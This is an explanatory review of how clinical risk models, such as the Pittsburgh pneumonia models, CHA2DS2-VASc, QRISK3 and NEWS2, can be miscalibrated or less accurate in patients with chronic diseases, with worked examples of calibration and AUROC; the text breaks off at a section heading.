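# How well clinical risk models work in patients with other chronic diseases, and how to measure and report the gaps

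## Risk models, comorbidities and the measures of performance

A clinical risk model is a formula, score or machine learning system that uses a patient's data to estimate the chance of a future health event, such as death, a sudden worsening, a return to hospital or a new disease. Clinicians use these estimates to decide which patients get closer attention, a drug or a place in a care program. A model can be right on average across a hospital and still be wrong about patients who have lung disease, heart failure or liver scarring in addition to the condition that brought them in. Researchers have studied this kind of error much less than differences in error by race or sex.

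### What goes in, what comes out, and who uses it

*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) counts both regression formulas and machine learning as predictive AI. In the paper, diagnostic models estimate whether a patient has a disease now, and prognostic models estimate what will happen over some period, so risk models are prognostic. The medical literature contains a great many risk models, but few have done much for patients. Matos and colleagues name two exceptions: FRAX, which estimates the risk of a fracture, and QRISK3, which estimates the risk of heart attack and stroke.

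A doctor can work out the simplest risk models at the bedside. CHA2DS2-VASc is a score for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart. The patient gets two points for a past stroke, two for being 75 or older (one for 65 to 74), and one each for female sex, heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and diseased arteries. The total ranges from 0 to 9 and corresponds to a yearly rate of stroke. If it passes a low threshold, the doctor offers a blood thinner.

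*Peeking into a black box* (Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard, 2022) examines a neural network that another team trained on intensive care records from a Boston hospital. The model uses 17 measurements from the first 48 hours of a stay, including heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and blood glucose, to estimate the probability that the patient will die before discharge. The threshold for a warning is 50%. The model is designed as an alert, but researchers use it mostly as a benchmark for new methods. None of the 17 inputs is a chronic disease, so heart failure, which adds a point in CHA2DS2-VASc, can affect this prediction only through measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure.

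Health systems use risk scores in very different ways. Each week, the US Veterans Health Administration calculates the risk of death within 90 days and within a year for all veterans in its primary care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm with two thresholds. The health system automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for a program with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the program would help.

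Most US hospitals now use predictive models. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) gives the often repeated figure of 65% for 2023. That figure is based on 2,425 acute-care hospitals' responses to an American Hospital Association survey, as *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) explains. Of the hospitals with models, 92% used them to predict how inpatients would fare and 79% to find outpatients at high risk. In the 2024 survey, the share of hospitals using predictive models was 71%, with 86% of hospitals in larger systems using them compared with 37% of independent ones. The American Hospital Association (2026) is asking hospitals about AI again this year.

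Fewer hospitals check their models than use them. McDill reports that in 2023, 61% of hospitals had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, and that well-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to do either than hospitals that bought theirs. By 2024, 57% had checked all or most of their models for bias. None of these figures measures how many hospitals checked their models in patients with a particular chronic disease.

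### Comorbidity and reason for admission

A comorbidity is a disease the patient has besides the condition or event the model is about. Three matter most in what follows. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) is a lasting narrowing of the airways, usually from smoking, that makes it hard to breathe out. In heart failure, the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs, and fluid collects in the lungs and legs. Cirrhosis is scarring of the liver caused by years of hepatitis, heavy drinking or fatty liver disease.

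A patient's comorbidities need not be the reason for admission. If a woman with COPD is admitted for a broken hip, an audit that sorts patients by reason for admission will put her with the orthopedic cases. A man with healthy lungs who is admitted for pneumonia will go with the respiratory cases. Many audits sort patients this way, and their results for "respiratory patients" show little about COPD, because that group mixes people with and without chronic lung disease and leaves out everyone with COPD who was admitted for something else.

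A disease group, by contrast, includes all the patients in an evaluation who have the disease, including the woman with the broken hip, and the comparison group includes those who don't. Identifying the patients with the disease from the records is a separate problem. A performance gap is a difference between the two groups in a stated measure of the model's performance.

Researchers often use the Charlson index, a weighted count of chronic diseases, to summarize how ill a person is overall. In the original 1987 version, COPD and heart failure count one point each, advanced liver disease three, and a cancer that has spread six. Röösli and colleagues used a version with 12 conditions. The index is useful for comparing the burden of illness between groups, but it can't replace information about the individual diseases. A patient with advanced liver disease scores three, as does one with COPD,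 heart failure and an old heart attack, but there is no reason to expect a model to make the same mistakes about both.

### The measures, worked from one table

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 hospital patients one of three risks of dying within 30 days. The numbers are invented.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Deaths predicted | Deaths that happened | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 650 | 13 | 26 | 624 |
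| 12.5% | 280 | 35 | 40 | 240 |
| 50% | 70 | 35 | 28 | 42 |
| All | 1,000 | 83 | 94 | 906 |

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the share of patients who have the event. The simplest check is the observed-to-expected ratio. The predicted risks add up to 83 deaths, and 94 patients died, so the ratio is 94/83, or 1.13. A ratio above 1 means that the model underestimated risk, here by a moderate amount. The errors in individual rows are larger, but they partly cancel in the total. In the lowest row, twice as many patients died as the model predicted (a ratio of 2.0), and in the highest row, fewer did (0.8).

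The calibration slope measures this pattern using odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Going down the table, the predicted odds rise sevenfold at each step (1/49, 1/7, 1), while the actual odds of death rise only fourfold (1/24, 1/6, 2/3). The slope is the logarithm of 4 divided by the logarithm of 7, or 0.71. Real data never line up this neatly, so statisticians get the slope by fitting a logistic regression of the outcome on the logarithm of the predicted odds. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with low risks predicted too low and high risks too high, and a slope above 1 means they are too close together.

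Discrimination, which is assessed separately, is how well the scores separate patients who died from those who lived. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random patient with the event scored higher than a random patient without it, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With 94 deaths and 906 survivors, there are 85,164 possible pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. The patient who died had the higher predicted risk in 49,152 pairs, and the two risks were equal in 27,000. Counting each tie as half gives 62,652 out of 85,164, an AUROC of 0.74.

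The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the model had given the three rows scores of 1%, 5% and 20%, the predicted deaths would drop to 34.5 and the observed-to-expected ratio would rise to 2.7, but the AUROC would still be 0.74, so a hospital that checked only the AUROC would miss the change.

The remaining measures need a threshold. If the alert goes off at a predicted risk of 10%, it flags 350 patients, of whom 68 die.

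- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the alert flags: 68 of 94, or 72%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom it leaves alone: 624 of 906, or 69%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the event: 68 of 350, or 19%.

Raising the threshold to 50% doubles the positive predictive value to 40% and increases specificity to 95%, but sensitivity falls to 30%, so the alert now misses seven deaths in ten. All three measures changed even though the model and the patients stayed the same. A comparison between groups that uses these measures therefore has to state the threshold.

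The intensive care model did well on some measures and poorly on others. On patients from the Boston hospital, Röösli and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.86, which most people would call good. At the 50% threshold, however, its sensitivity was 26%, so it missed about three deaths in four. It classed 90% of patients correctly, but since only 11.6% died, predicting that everyone would survive would have been 88% accurate. When the team ran the same model on patients from Stanford, the AUROC fell slightly to 0.83, but calibration worsened much more. The ratio of actual to average predicted mortality rose from about 1.1 in Boston (11.6% against 10.4%) to about 1.5 at Stanford (10.2% against 7.0%).

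Published evaluations nonetheless report discrimination more often than calibration, according to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024). The paper recommends reporting both, along with clinical utility, meaning whether decisions made with the model turn out better on average (usually measured by net benefit).

### Illness as a yardstick, and illness as a group

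Any of these measures can be calculated separately for different groups of patients. Fairness audits do this, nearly always for the same groups. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, reviewed 467 studies and found that 55.9% looked at race or ethnicity, 51.6% at sex or gender and 30.2% at age. Health condition came seventh, also behind socioeconomic status, skin tone and location. It is reasonable to start with groups that medicine is known to have treated badly, but an audit with a fixed list can miss others, such as people with a past cancer, an example given by Neher and Wolfson (2026) in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*.

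These audits do include chronic disease, usually as a measure of how much care people need. The best-known example is Obermeyer and colleagues' study of a commercial algorithm, one of a class of tools that by industry estimates covers about 200 million people in the US each year. They had the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital. They tested a form of calibration by checking whether Black and white patients with the same score had the same average number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile, the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 conditions and white patients 3.8.

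The disparity arose because the developers had chosen to predict the cost of future care. Access to care is unequal, so the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were equally ill. Black patients could therefore be much sicker than white patients with the same predicted cost. Removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

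Röösli and colleagues borrowed the idea for the intensive care model, plotting the Charlson index against the risk score percentile at Stanford, with separate curves by insurance, sex and ethnicity. At a given risk score, patients on Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers people over 65, scored about one point higher on the Charlson index than the others. Among high-risk patients, those on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, had a heavy burden of chronic disease, while the privately insured had a light one. This difference disappeared after the team retrained the model on Stanford data.

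This is weaker evidence than the Obermeyer study it imitates. The algorithm in that study was meant to find people with complex health needs, so a count of illnesses is a fair test of it. The intensive care model predicts death in hospital, and its predictions could be accurate even if patients with equal scores differed in chronic illness. A healthy person after a car crash and a frail one with pneumonia, for example, may run the same risk. The paper's stronger evidence is its direct finding that the model underestimated the risk of death for Medicare patients.

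Both studies compare demographic groups, with the disease as the outcome. A disease can also define the groups. For example, a study can compare patients with and without COPD, using the event the model was built to predict as the outcome. Neher and Wolfson write the basic quantity as δ(z) = E[Y − ŝ | Z = z], where Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, ŝ is the predicted risk, Z = z identifies the group, and E is the average. A positive δ means that the model underestimates risk in that group.

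Grouping patients by chronic disease differs from grouping them by race because people with a disease such as heart failure really are more likely to die. A model that gave them the same average risk as everyone else would be a bad model. Matos and colleagues accordingly list comorbidities among the legitimate reasons for risk estimates to differ. Models should therefore be tested on how well their scores match outcomes in each group, not on whether the groups' scores are equal. Even equal performance may be too much to demand. Matos and colleagues note that some researchers think performance naturally varies between groups and that the aim should be a minimum acceptable level for each.

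Suppose 100 of the 1,000 invented patients have cirrhosis. The model predicted 11 deaths among them and 22 died, so δ is 0.11, or 11 percentage points. It predicted 72 deaths among the other 900, and 72 died. The model is therefore right on average for 90% of patients but predicts only half the deaths in the other 10%. The hospital's overall ratio of 1.13 could be mistaken for a mild error across all patients. When do models perform worse in this way for patients with a chronic disease, and how can we detect it?

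## Why a model can work less well in patients with a chronic disease

A chronic disease can make a risk model work less well in at least eight ways. For example, it can change the treatment patients get, the readings that are normal for them, the tests their doctors order, how well the records describe their illness, and what they die of. An audit of past data will miss some of these problems because the model still looks accurate on that data.

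### Treatment hidden in the outcome

The best-known case comes from a 1990s project in Pittsburgh that aimed to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods of predicting death, using the records of 14,199 adults from 78 US hospitals. Of these patients, 1,542 (10.86%) died in hospital. One method produced readable if-then rules. Some were sensible, such as the rule that a systolic blood pressure below 60 means high risk (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*). But according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the method also produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

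The project's doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought the lower death rate among patients with asthma was real. These patients usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked well enough to bring their death rate below that of other patients. The models' inputs described patients on arrival and the outcome was survival, so the data didn't show the treatment in between. A model could learn only that asthma was associated with a low risk of death. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home might have withheld the intensive care that kept the risk low.

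The most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUROC about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on these patients. The team decided it was too risky to use. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by retraining the network without asthma patients, but they could not see what other patterns of this kind it had learned. They chose logistic regression instead, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but in a regression anyone can find the weight for asthma and change it. The team gave up little accuracy on these data. Cooper and colleagues found that the share of deaths among predicted survivors differed by less than one percentage point between the eight models.

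Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of model to the same patients. It adds up separate terms:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve for one input, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of inputs. The model's AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered it too, an effect nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also get care earlier and get more of it.

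An expert can repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero or changing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Every term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one doesn't raise or lower the other predictions overall. The expert must use medical judgment to decide how far above zero to set the term, because the database contains no patients who stayed at home. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, argues that deleting asthma from the data would not solve the problem. Wheezing, for example, is also an input and could act as a proxy for asthma. It is safer to keep asthma in the data during training and edit its term afterwards.

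A model with this fault can easily pass an ordinary audit. One of Ambrosino and colleagues' rule sets labeled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low risk, and only 15 of them died, which met the doctors' target of about 1%. But all 1,521 had received hospital care. Checking the patients with asthma separately doesn't reveal the fault either. Suppose that 30 of 500 patients with asthma die despite intensive care (invented numbers). A model trained on such patients predicts about 30 deaths, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 1.0 and the model appears accurate. The ratio rises to 2.5 only after the hospital has sent 500 similar patients home and 75 of them have died.

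In both of their 1990s papers, the Pittsburgh researchers acknowledge assuming that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. In the case of the asthma rule, doctors had good reason to think this assumption was false. A trial that sent patients home at random would test it, but Cooper and colleagues rule that out as unethical. The follow-up, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), used data from 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home. Its bad outcomes were death, severe complications, and intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac arrest or shock. An asthma patient who survives respiratory failure because of intensive care therefore no longer looks like a low-risk patient.

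Hidden treatment can also make an accurate model appear to perform poorly. Neher and Wolfson note that if one group receives an effective treatment more often, a model that correctly predicts untreated risk will seem to overestimate risk in that group. They propose comparing predictions with an estimate of what would have happened without treatment. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) evaluates models in a similar way, using estimates of the survival times patients would have had without statins. Such estimates require some comparable untreated patients, and there may have been very few in the asthma case.

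Caruana and colleagues state the intensive care explanation as fact, but Caruana's later account presents it as what the doctors thought probable, together with the idea that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner. Neither account gives figures for how many went to intensive care. Newer data suggest that treatment may not fully explain the lower death rate in patients with asthma. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* looked at people with severe sepsis who were all in intensive care already. Of 125 with stable asthma, 21.6% died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of 2,327 without asthma. These are raw percentages, and the asthma patients may have been younger or less ill on admission. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, which pooled Spanish studies of COVID-19, also found 22% lower odds of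 death in patients with asthma.

*Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality* found higher mortality among patients hospitalized with COVID-19 who also had COPD, but not among those with asthma. This need not contradict the pneumonia model, in which chronic lung disease lowered the predicted risk, because that model estimates the effect of lung disease after accounting for breathing rate, blood oxygen and other factors.

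Whether the asthma term is an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana notes that an insurer setting money aside for future care would be right to rely on the term, since its customers will get the usual treatment. It becomes dangerous when the prediction is used to decide who gets that treatment.

### A different normal

A person with severe COPD may live for years with a blood oxygen level that would be an emergency in anyone else. Many people with chronic kidney disease have a permanently raised creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally clear. A model that sees only today's value can't tell a long-standing abnormality from a new one. It learns what the value means for the average patient, and so overestimates the risk of someone who is stable at an abnormal level. (Bedside scores that give points for low oxygen do this in COPD.)

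A model can also underestimate risk when a sick patient's readings look normal. If someone whose systolic blood pressure is usually 170 arrives with 110, the reading looks healthy but the fall may be serious. Patients with cirrhosis often lose muscle, which produces creatinine, so their creatinine can be normal even when their kidneys are failing.

The Pittsburgh database had this problem because its experts set one normal range per measurement for all patients: an arterial oxygen pressure of 76 mmHg or more, a carbon dioxide pressure of up to 44 mmHg, and a systolic blood pressure above 90 mmHg. This could partly explain the surprising negative term for chronic lung disease. If the model adds the same risk for low oxygen in every patient, it adds too much for patients whose oxygen is always low, and a negative term for lung disease would compensate. This explanation is a guess, but if it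 is right, an expert who deleted the term as a treatment artifact would make predictions for these patients worse.

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) use the term "presentation shift" for the general situation in which an outcome is equally common in two groups, but patients who have it look different in the data. They show that even the best possible model that doesn't use group membership is then not the best for each group, and that adding membership as an input should help.

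### Interactions that a simple score leaves out

CHA2DS2-VASc adds one point for heart failure whether patients are 50 or 85 and whatever other diseases they have. Adding points in this way assumes that each disease has the same effect in everybody, which wasn't true of cancer in the pneumonia data. Caruana and colleagues found that risk rose with age, as expected, among patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it was highest in the youngest and declined with age. They attributed this to the difference between childhood and adult cancers.

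A score with a single weight for cancer would underestimate risk in younger cancer patients and overestimate it in older ones. An audit of cancer patients as one group could miss both errors because they can cancel out. If a standard logistic regression includes a disease as an input, fitting the model makes the total number of predicted deaths among patients with that disease equal the actual number in the training data. An auditor would see the errors only after dividing the group further, by age or by a second disease.

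Interactions between inputs also hardly change the AUROC. Caruana and colleagues' model used 10 of 1,035 possible pairs of inputs, and adding them raised the AUROC from 0.854 to 0.858. A developer who looked only at that gain might leave the pairs out, though they could make a large difference for a 30-year-old with cancer.

A difference in what is normal for a patient is, strictly, also an interaction between the disease and a measurement, but the fix is different. For age and cancer, the model only has to combine two variables it already includes. For low oxygen in COPD, the best fix is to add the patient's usual oxygen level, which most models lack.

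### Too few patients to learn from

A model's training data must include enough patients with a disease, and enough events among them, for the model to learn how they differ from other patients. Cooper and colleagues trained neural networks on between 100 and 6,000 patients and found little improvement beyond about 3,000. That finding applies to pneumonia patients as a whole, so a training set of 9,847 could still have too few patients with a particular chronic disease. If 5% of the 9,847 had cirrhosis, the set would include about 490 patients with cirrhosis and, at the average death rate, about 54 deaths among them.

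With so few events, a flexible model may fit noise in the data, while a more constrained one will estimate the group's risk as if its patients were like everyone else. Either model can overestimate or underestimate risk, and the error can change each time the developers retrain it. Caruana and colleagues showed this variation by training their model on 100 random resamples of the data and drawing error bars on each curve. Risk appeared to fall above the age of 100, but the error bars were very wide, and they dismiss the fall as probably an artifact. Risk also seemed to level off or even dip between three and six other diseases, but the error bars were wide enough to be consistent with a roughly flat line from three to eight.

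*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) looks for groups of patients about whom different models disagree. Among groups with enough patients, the disagreement was clearest for people with cardiac diagnoses. Results for smaller groups within the cardiac patients were less certain. Disagreement shows that at least some of the models are wrong about these patients, but not which ones or why, and the paper recommends using it only to decide what to investigate next.

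A shortage of patients in the test data, by contrast, makes a gap hard to measure, whatever its cause. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) could not establish differences in performance by ethnicity because there were too few patients who weren't white. Groups that are scarce in the training data are usually scarce in the test data too, so a gap caused by too little training data is hardest to prove in the groups most likely to have it.

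### Labels and codes that are less reliable

Recorded outcomes are often wrong. Breathlessness from heart failure is easy to attribute to COPD, so a patient with COPD may have heart failure that no one records. A model trained on such records to predict new heart failure will underestimate the risk in people with COPD. An audit that uses the same records will miss this error because the predictions will match the recorded outcomes.

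*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) found that underdiagnosis in one group's training labels does more harm when the model can tell the groups apart. The researchers tested medical image classifiers. For each dataset and patient characteristic, they trained ten models on labels with artificial underdiagnosis in one group and ten on clean labels, then tested all of them on clean labels. When the groups were hard to distinguish in the images, the bad labels did no significant harm, because the models applied what they had learned from the correctly labeled patients to the underdiagnosed group. As the groups became easier to distinguish, performance worsened in the underdiagnosed group. If the result carries over to health records, underdiagnosis in the training labels would be a particular problem for patients with chronic disease, because diagnosis codes and prescriptions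 usually make them very easy to distinguish.

The label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing, as the cost of care did in Obermeyer and colleagues' study. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) isolates this cause using synthetic data made from that study's records. It compares two regressions with the same inputs, one trained to predict cost and the other to predict the number of chronic conditions. Since only the label differs, any change in the gap between Black and white patients must come from the label. Predicting conditions instead of cost shrank the gap by 0.47 conditions, to 0.13. Among patients with high blood pressure, it shrank by 0.36. Because the data are synthetic, the figures are weak evidence about the real patients, but the design would work just as well for comparing patients by disease.

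### Tests ordered more often in known patients

Doctors order tests when they are worried, so a missing result is informative. The Pittsburgh database recorded both normal and missing values as zero. Most patients had a zero for blood urea nitrogen, another measure of kidney function, and Caruana and colleagues' model gave them a lower risk, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. Heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, and no recorded value fell between 40 and 120, the range that covers nearly all healthy people.

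Whether a patient was tested is a less reliable sign of health in people with a chronic disease than in the average patient, for whom having no test is a reasonable sign of health. A clinic may check every kidney patient's blood at every visit, so a test result no longer shows that a doctor was worried, and a model that treats testing as a warning sign will overestimate these patients' risk. If a patient's usual clinic keeps separate records, the hospital's model has no record of the tests and will treat a sick patient as healthy.

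The same is true of visit counts. In a second dataset, of nearly 300,000 hospital patients, Caruana and colleagues predicted who would return within 30 days of discharge. A few recent outpatient visits raised a patient's predicted risk, but 100 to 200 in a year lowered it. Many patients with that many visits were on dialysis and came to the hospital once or twice a week for treatment. The model had enough data to learn this pattern, but a simpler one that added a little risk for each visit would have ranked all of these patients among those at highest risk.

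### Death from another cause

Someone who dies of lung cancer this year can't have a stroke later. Statisticians call death from another cause a competing risk. Many models for long-term risk handle it by censoring, which means they drop the patient from the calculation at death, as they would someone who had moved away and could still have a stroke. The resulting figure is roughly the risk patients would have if they couldn't die of anything else.

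For healthy people the difference is small. Suppose that two patients each have a 1.2% yearly rate of heart attack or stroke, and that the rate of death from other causes is 1% a year for one and 8% a year for the other, who has severe COPD. With censoring, the ten-year risk is the same for both:

1 − exp(−0.012 × 10) = 11.3%

The chance that the event actually happens is

[a / (a + d)] × [1 − exp(−(a + d) × 10)]

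where a is the yearly rate of the event and d that of death from other causes. This gives 10.8% for the healthy patient and 7.8% for the one with COPD. British guidance recommends statins from a risk of 10%, so the choice of method decides which side of the line the second patient falls on.

*Cancer history as a predictor in cardiovascular risk scores* explains that QRISK3 uses censoring. In *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK*, Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues (2022) report that the recommended tools overpredict heart attacks and strokes in older people and people with several diseases. They developed a model that accounts for deaths from other causes. *Stroke risk in older British men* found that several established scores overpredicted stroke risk, and that the overprediction was somewhat larger when non-stroke deaths were counted properly.

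An audit can repeat the model's mistake. If the auditor also censors deaths when calculating how many people had a stroke, the predicted and observed figures both fail to account for those deaths properly. The readmission model can have the same problem over a much shorter period. Caruana and colleagues mention that some very elderly patients die at home after discharge and then appear in the data as patients who didn't need to come back.

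### Events that are harder to foresee

Some emergencies build up over months, and a model can predict them from the patient's prescriptions and clinic visits. Others, such as a fall downstairs, happen without these earlier records to signal them. If a disease mostly leads to emergencies that earlier records don't signal, a model will miss more emergencies in patients with that disease, even if nothing is wrong with its data or design.

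The best evidence comes from SPARRA, a score that estimates a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission within a year. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for about 80% of the Scottish population. In *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024) checked the score on about 4.3 million people. They counted either death or emergency admission as an event, which avoids the problem of competing deaths. The score was generally well calibrated in every group they examined, but error rates differed a lot between groups. For example, among people with scores below any given threshold, those over 65 were more likely to have an event than those under 25.

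A model can be well calibrated in two groups and still have different error rates in them, because the groups' scores are spread differently. If the threshold is 10%, older people below it may mostly have scores of 7% or 8%, while younger people below it mostly have scores of 3% or 4%. Both sets of predictions can be right.

Thoma and colleagues then compared the causes of emergencies in people who had scored below 10% with the causes of all emergencies. Accidents, self-harm and other external causes were overrepresented in several low-scoring groups, especially men and people under 25. Digestive emergencies were also hard to predict. Respiratory emergencies were easier, particularly in people over 65. Circulatory emergencies were relatively easy to predict in the whole population but hard in people over 65.

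The groups in this study are demographic, so it offers only indirect evidence about chronic disease. Its results suggest that a score like SPARRA may predict COPD admissions fairly well. They don't show how well it predicts cirrhosis admissions, because the researchers grouped admissions by the first letter of the diagnosis code, and the codes for liver disease and appendicitis start with the same letter.

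Thoma and colleagues argue against adjusting the score to equalize the error rates, because this would make it worse at predicting admissions overall. Their argument seems right for accidents, but less obviously right for circulatory emergencies in older people, which might be easier to predict with better inputs.

### Telling the causes apart

Pfohl and colleagues suggest a useful first test, which is to check whether having the disease still helps to predict the outcome once the model's inputs are known. If it doesn't, a difference in AUROC may only reflect case mix. If it does, the model is missing something about the disease. The test can't detect hidden treatment or bad labels, because it relies on the recorded outcomes. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that it can fail if patients' inclusion in the dataset depends on how ill they were, as in a database of people whom doctors chose to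 admit.

Beyond that, each cause should leave its own trace.

| Cause | Typical error in the disease group | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden treatment | None on past data; risk too low if treatment stops | The group gets more or earlier treatment at the same severity, and its advantage shrinks among patients with equal treatment |
| A different normal | Too high for stable patients, too low after a fall into the normal range | The error disappears when the model uses the change from the patient's usual value |
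| Missing interaction | Opposite errors that cancel within the group | The error varies with age or a second disease, and combining existing inputs removes it |
| Few training patients | Either direction | Predictions for the group change a lot when the model is retrained on resampled patients |
| Unreliable labels | Too low where records miss events | A review of patient charts finds more unrecorded events in this group than in others |
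| Selective testing | Too high in routinely tested patients, too low where results are missing | The error differs between tested and untested patients and changes when testing policy does |
| Competing deaths | Too high | The error appears when other deaths count as ending the risk, and shrinks with censoring |
| Unforeseeable events | Missed events despite good calibration | The missed events come mostly from a few causes |

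Several causes can act at once, so a pattern that fits one of them is only weak evidence for it. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) found that AUROC was lower in demographic groups with more events (correlation −0.78). Case mix could produce this pattern, but the paper rightly does not conclude that it was the cause.

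Attributions are more convincing when researchers change one thing and measure the gap again, as in the comparison of cost and illness labels. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives another example, using a method called SHIFT that finds groups in which a model has lost accuracy and tests which inputs could explain the loss. In one case, the main candidate was the number of emergency department visits. SHIFT flagged changes in both its distribution and its relation to the outcome. This combination can mean that the definition of a variable has changed, and the researchers found that the software had been extracting the count incorrectly. After they corrected it, the change in the patients' characteristics no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in the group.

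## Early warning scores in patients with chronic lung or liver disease

Nurses in British hospitals regularly measure each patient's breathing, pulse, blood pressure, temperature and blood oxygen. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) combines these readings into one number, which staff use to decide how quickly someone more senior should come to the bedside. The Royal College of Physicians launched it in 2012, and NHS England now requires the updated version in ambulances and acute hospitals, according to *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* (2026). NEWS applies a single definition of normal to nearly every adult. Researchers have used more than six million sets of vital signs to measure the effect on NEWS when a patient's normal readings differ from that definition, whereas the effect of such differences in the Pittsburgh pneumonia data was a guess.

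### How the points add up

The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) assigns zero to three points to each of six measurements, depending on how far it is from normal, and adds two points if the patient needs extra oxygen, for a maximum of 20. A breathing rate of 12 to 20 a minute scores zero, 21 to 24 scores two, and 25 or more scores three. A systolic blood pressure of 101 to 110 scores one, 91 to 100 scores two, and 90 or less scores three. Pulse, temperature, consciousness and oxygen saturation (the percentage of hemoglobin carrying oxygen, usually measured with a finger clip) are scored in the same way.

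A total of 5 triggers an urgent review, usually by a ward doctor, and a total of 7 triggers an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills. A score of 3 on any one measurement also triggers an urgent review. The college's later *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020) calls for the assessment within 60 minutes at a total of 5 or 6 and within 30 minutes at 7 or more.

On the original scale, an oxygen saturation of 96% or more scores no points and 91% or less scores three. But for some people with severe COPD, doctors aim for 88% to 92%. These patients have type 2 (hypercapnic) respiratory failure, in which blood oxygen is low and carbon dioxide is high, and too much oxygen can raise their carbon dioxide dangerously. A patient at 90% on extra oxygen is within the target range, yet he scores three points for the saturation and two for the oxygen. Those five points are enough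 to trigger an urgent review, even if his other vital signs are normal.

The original score could also encourage the wrong treatment. If a nurse turns up the oxygen until the saturation reaches 96%, the total falls from 5 to 2, although the patient may now be in more danger. The group that designed NEWS expected COPD patients to reach 5 often, and thought the resulting review would be useful because a senior clinician would set the right oxygen target. The college later concluded from hospitals' feedback that the score was a hazard for these patients.

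The designers also considered adding points for comorbidities but decided against it, partly because the vital signs should already reflect the effects of other diseases. Severe COPD affects the vital signs all the time, so patients score points even when they are stable.

### The second oxygen scale

NEWS2, published in December 2017, added a second oxygen scale and three points for new confusion. The points below come from the Royal College of Physicians' chart.

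| Points | Scale 1 | Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% or more | 88–92%, or 93% or more without extra oxygen |
| 1 | 94–95% | 86–87%, or 93–94% on oxygen |
| 2 | 92–93% | 84–85%, or 95–96% on oxygen |
| 3 | 91% or less | 83% or less, or 97% or more on oxygen |

On Scale 2, the patient at 90% on oxygen scores 2 instead of 5. Turning up his oxygen until his saturation reaches 97% now raises the total to 5.

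The college reserves Scale 2 for patients in whom a blood gas test, during this admission or an earlier one, has confirmed type 2 respiratory failure. A diagnosis of COPD alone isn't enough. A competent clinician must make the decision and write it in the notes. All other patients stay on Scale 1. Hodgson and colleagues (2018), in *NEWS 2 – too little evidence to implement?*, cite a national audit of COPD flare-ups in which 78% of patients had a blood gas test. Of those tested, 44% had high carbon dioxide, so more than half had no high reading on that test to justify Scale 2.

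### One threshold, different errors

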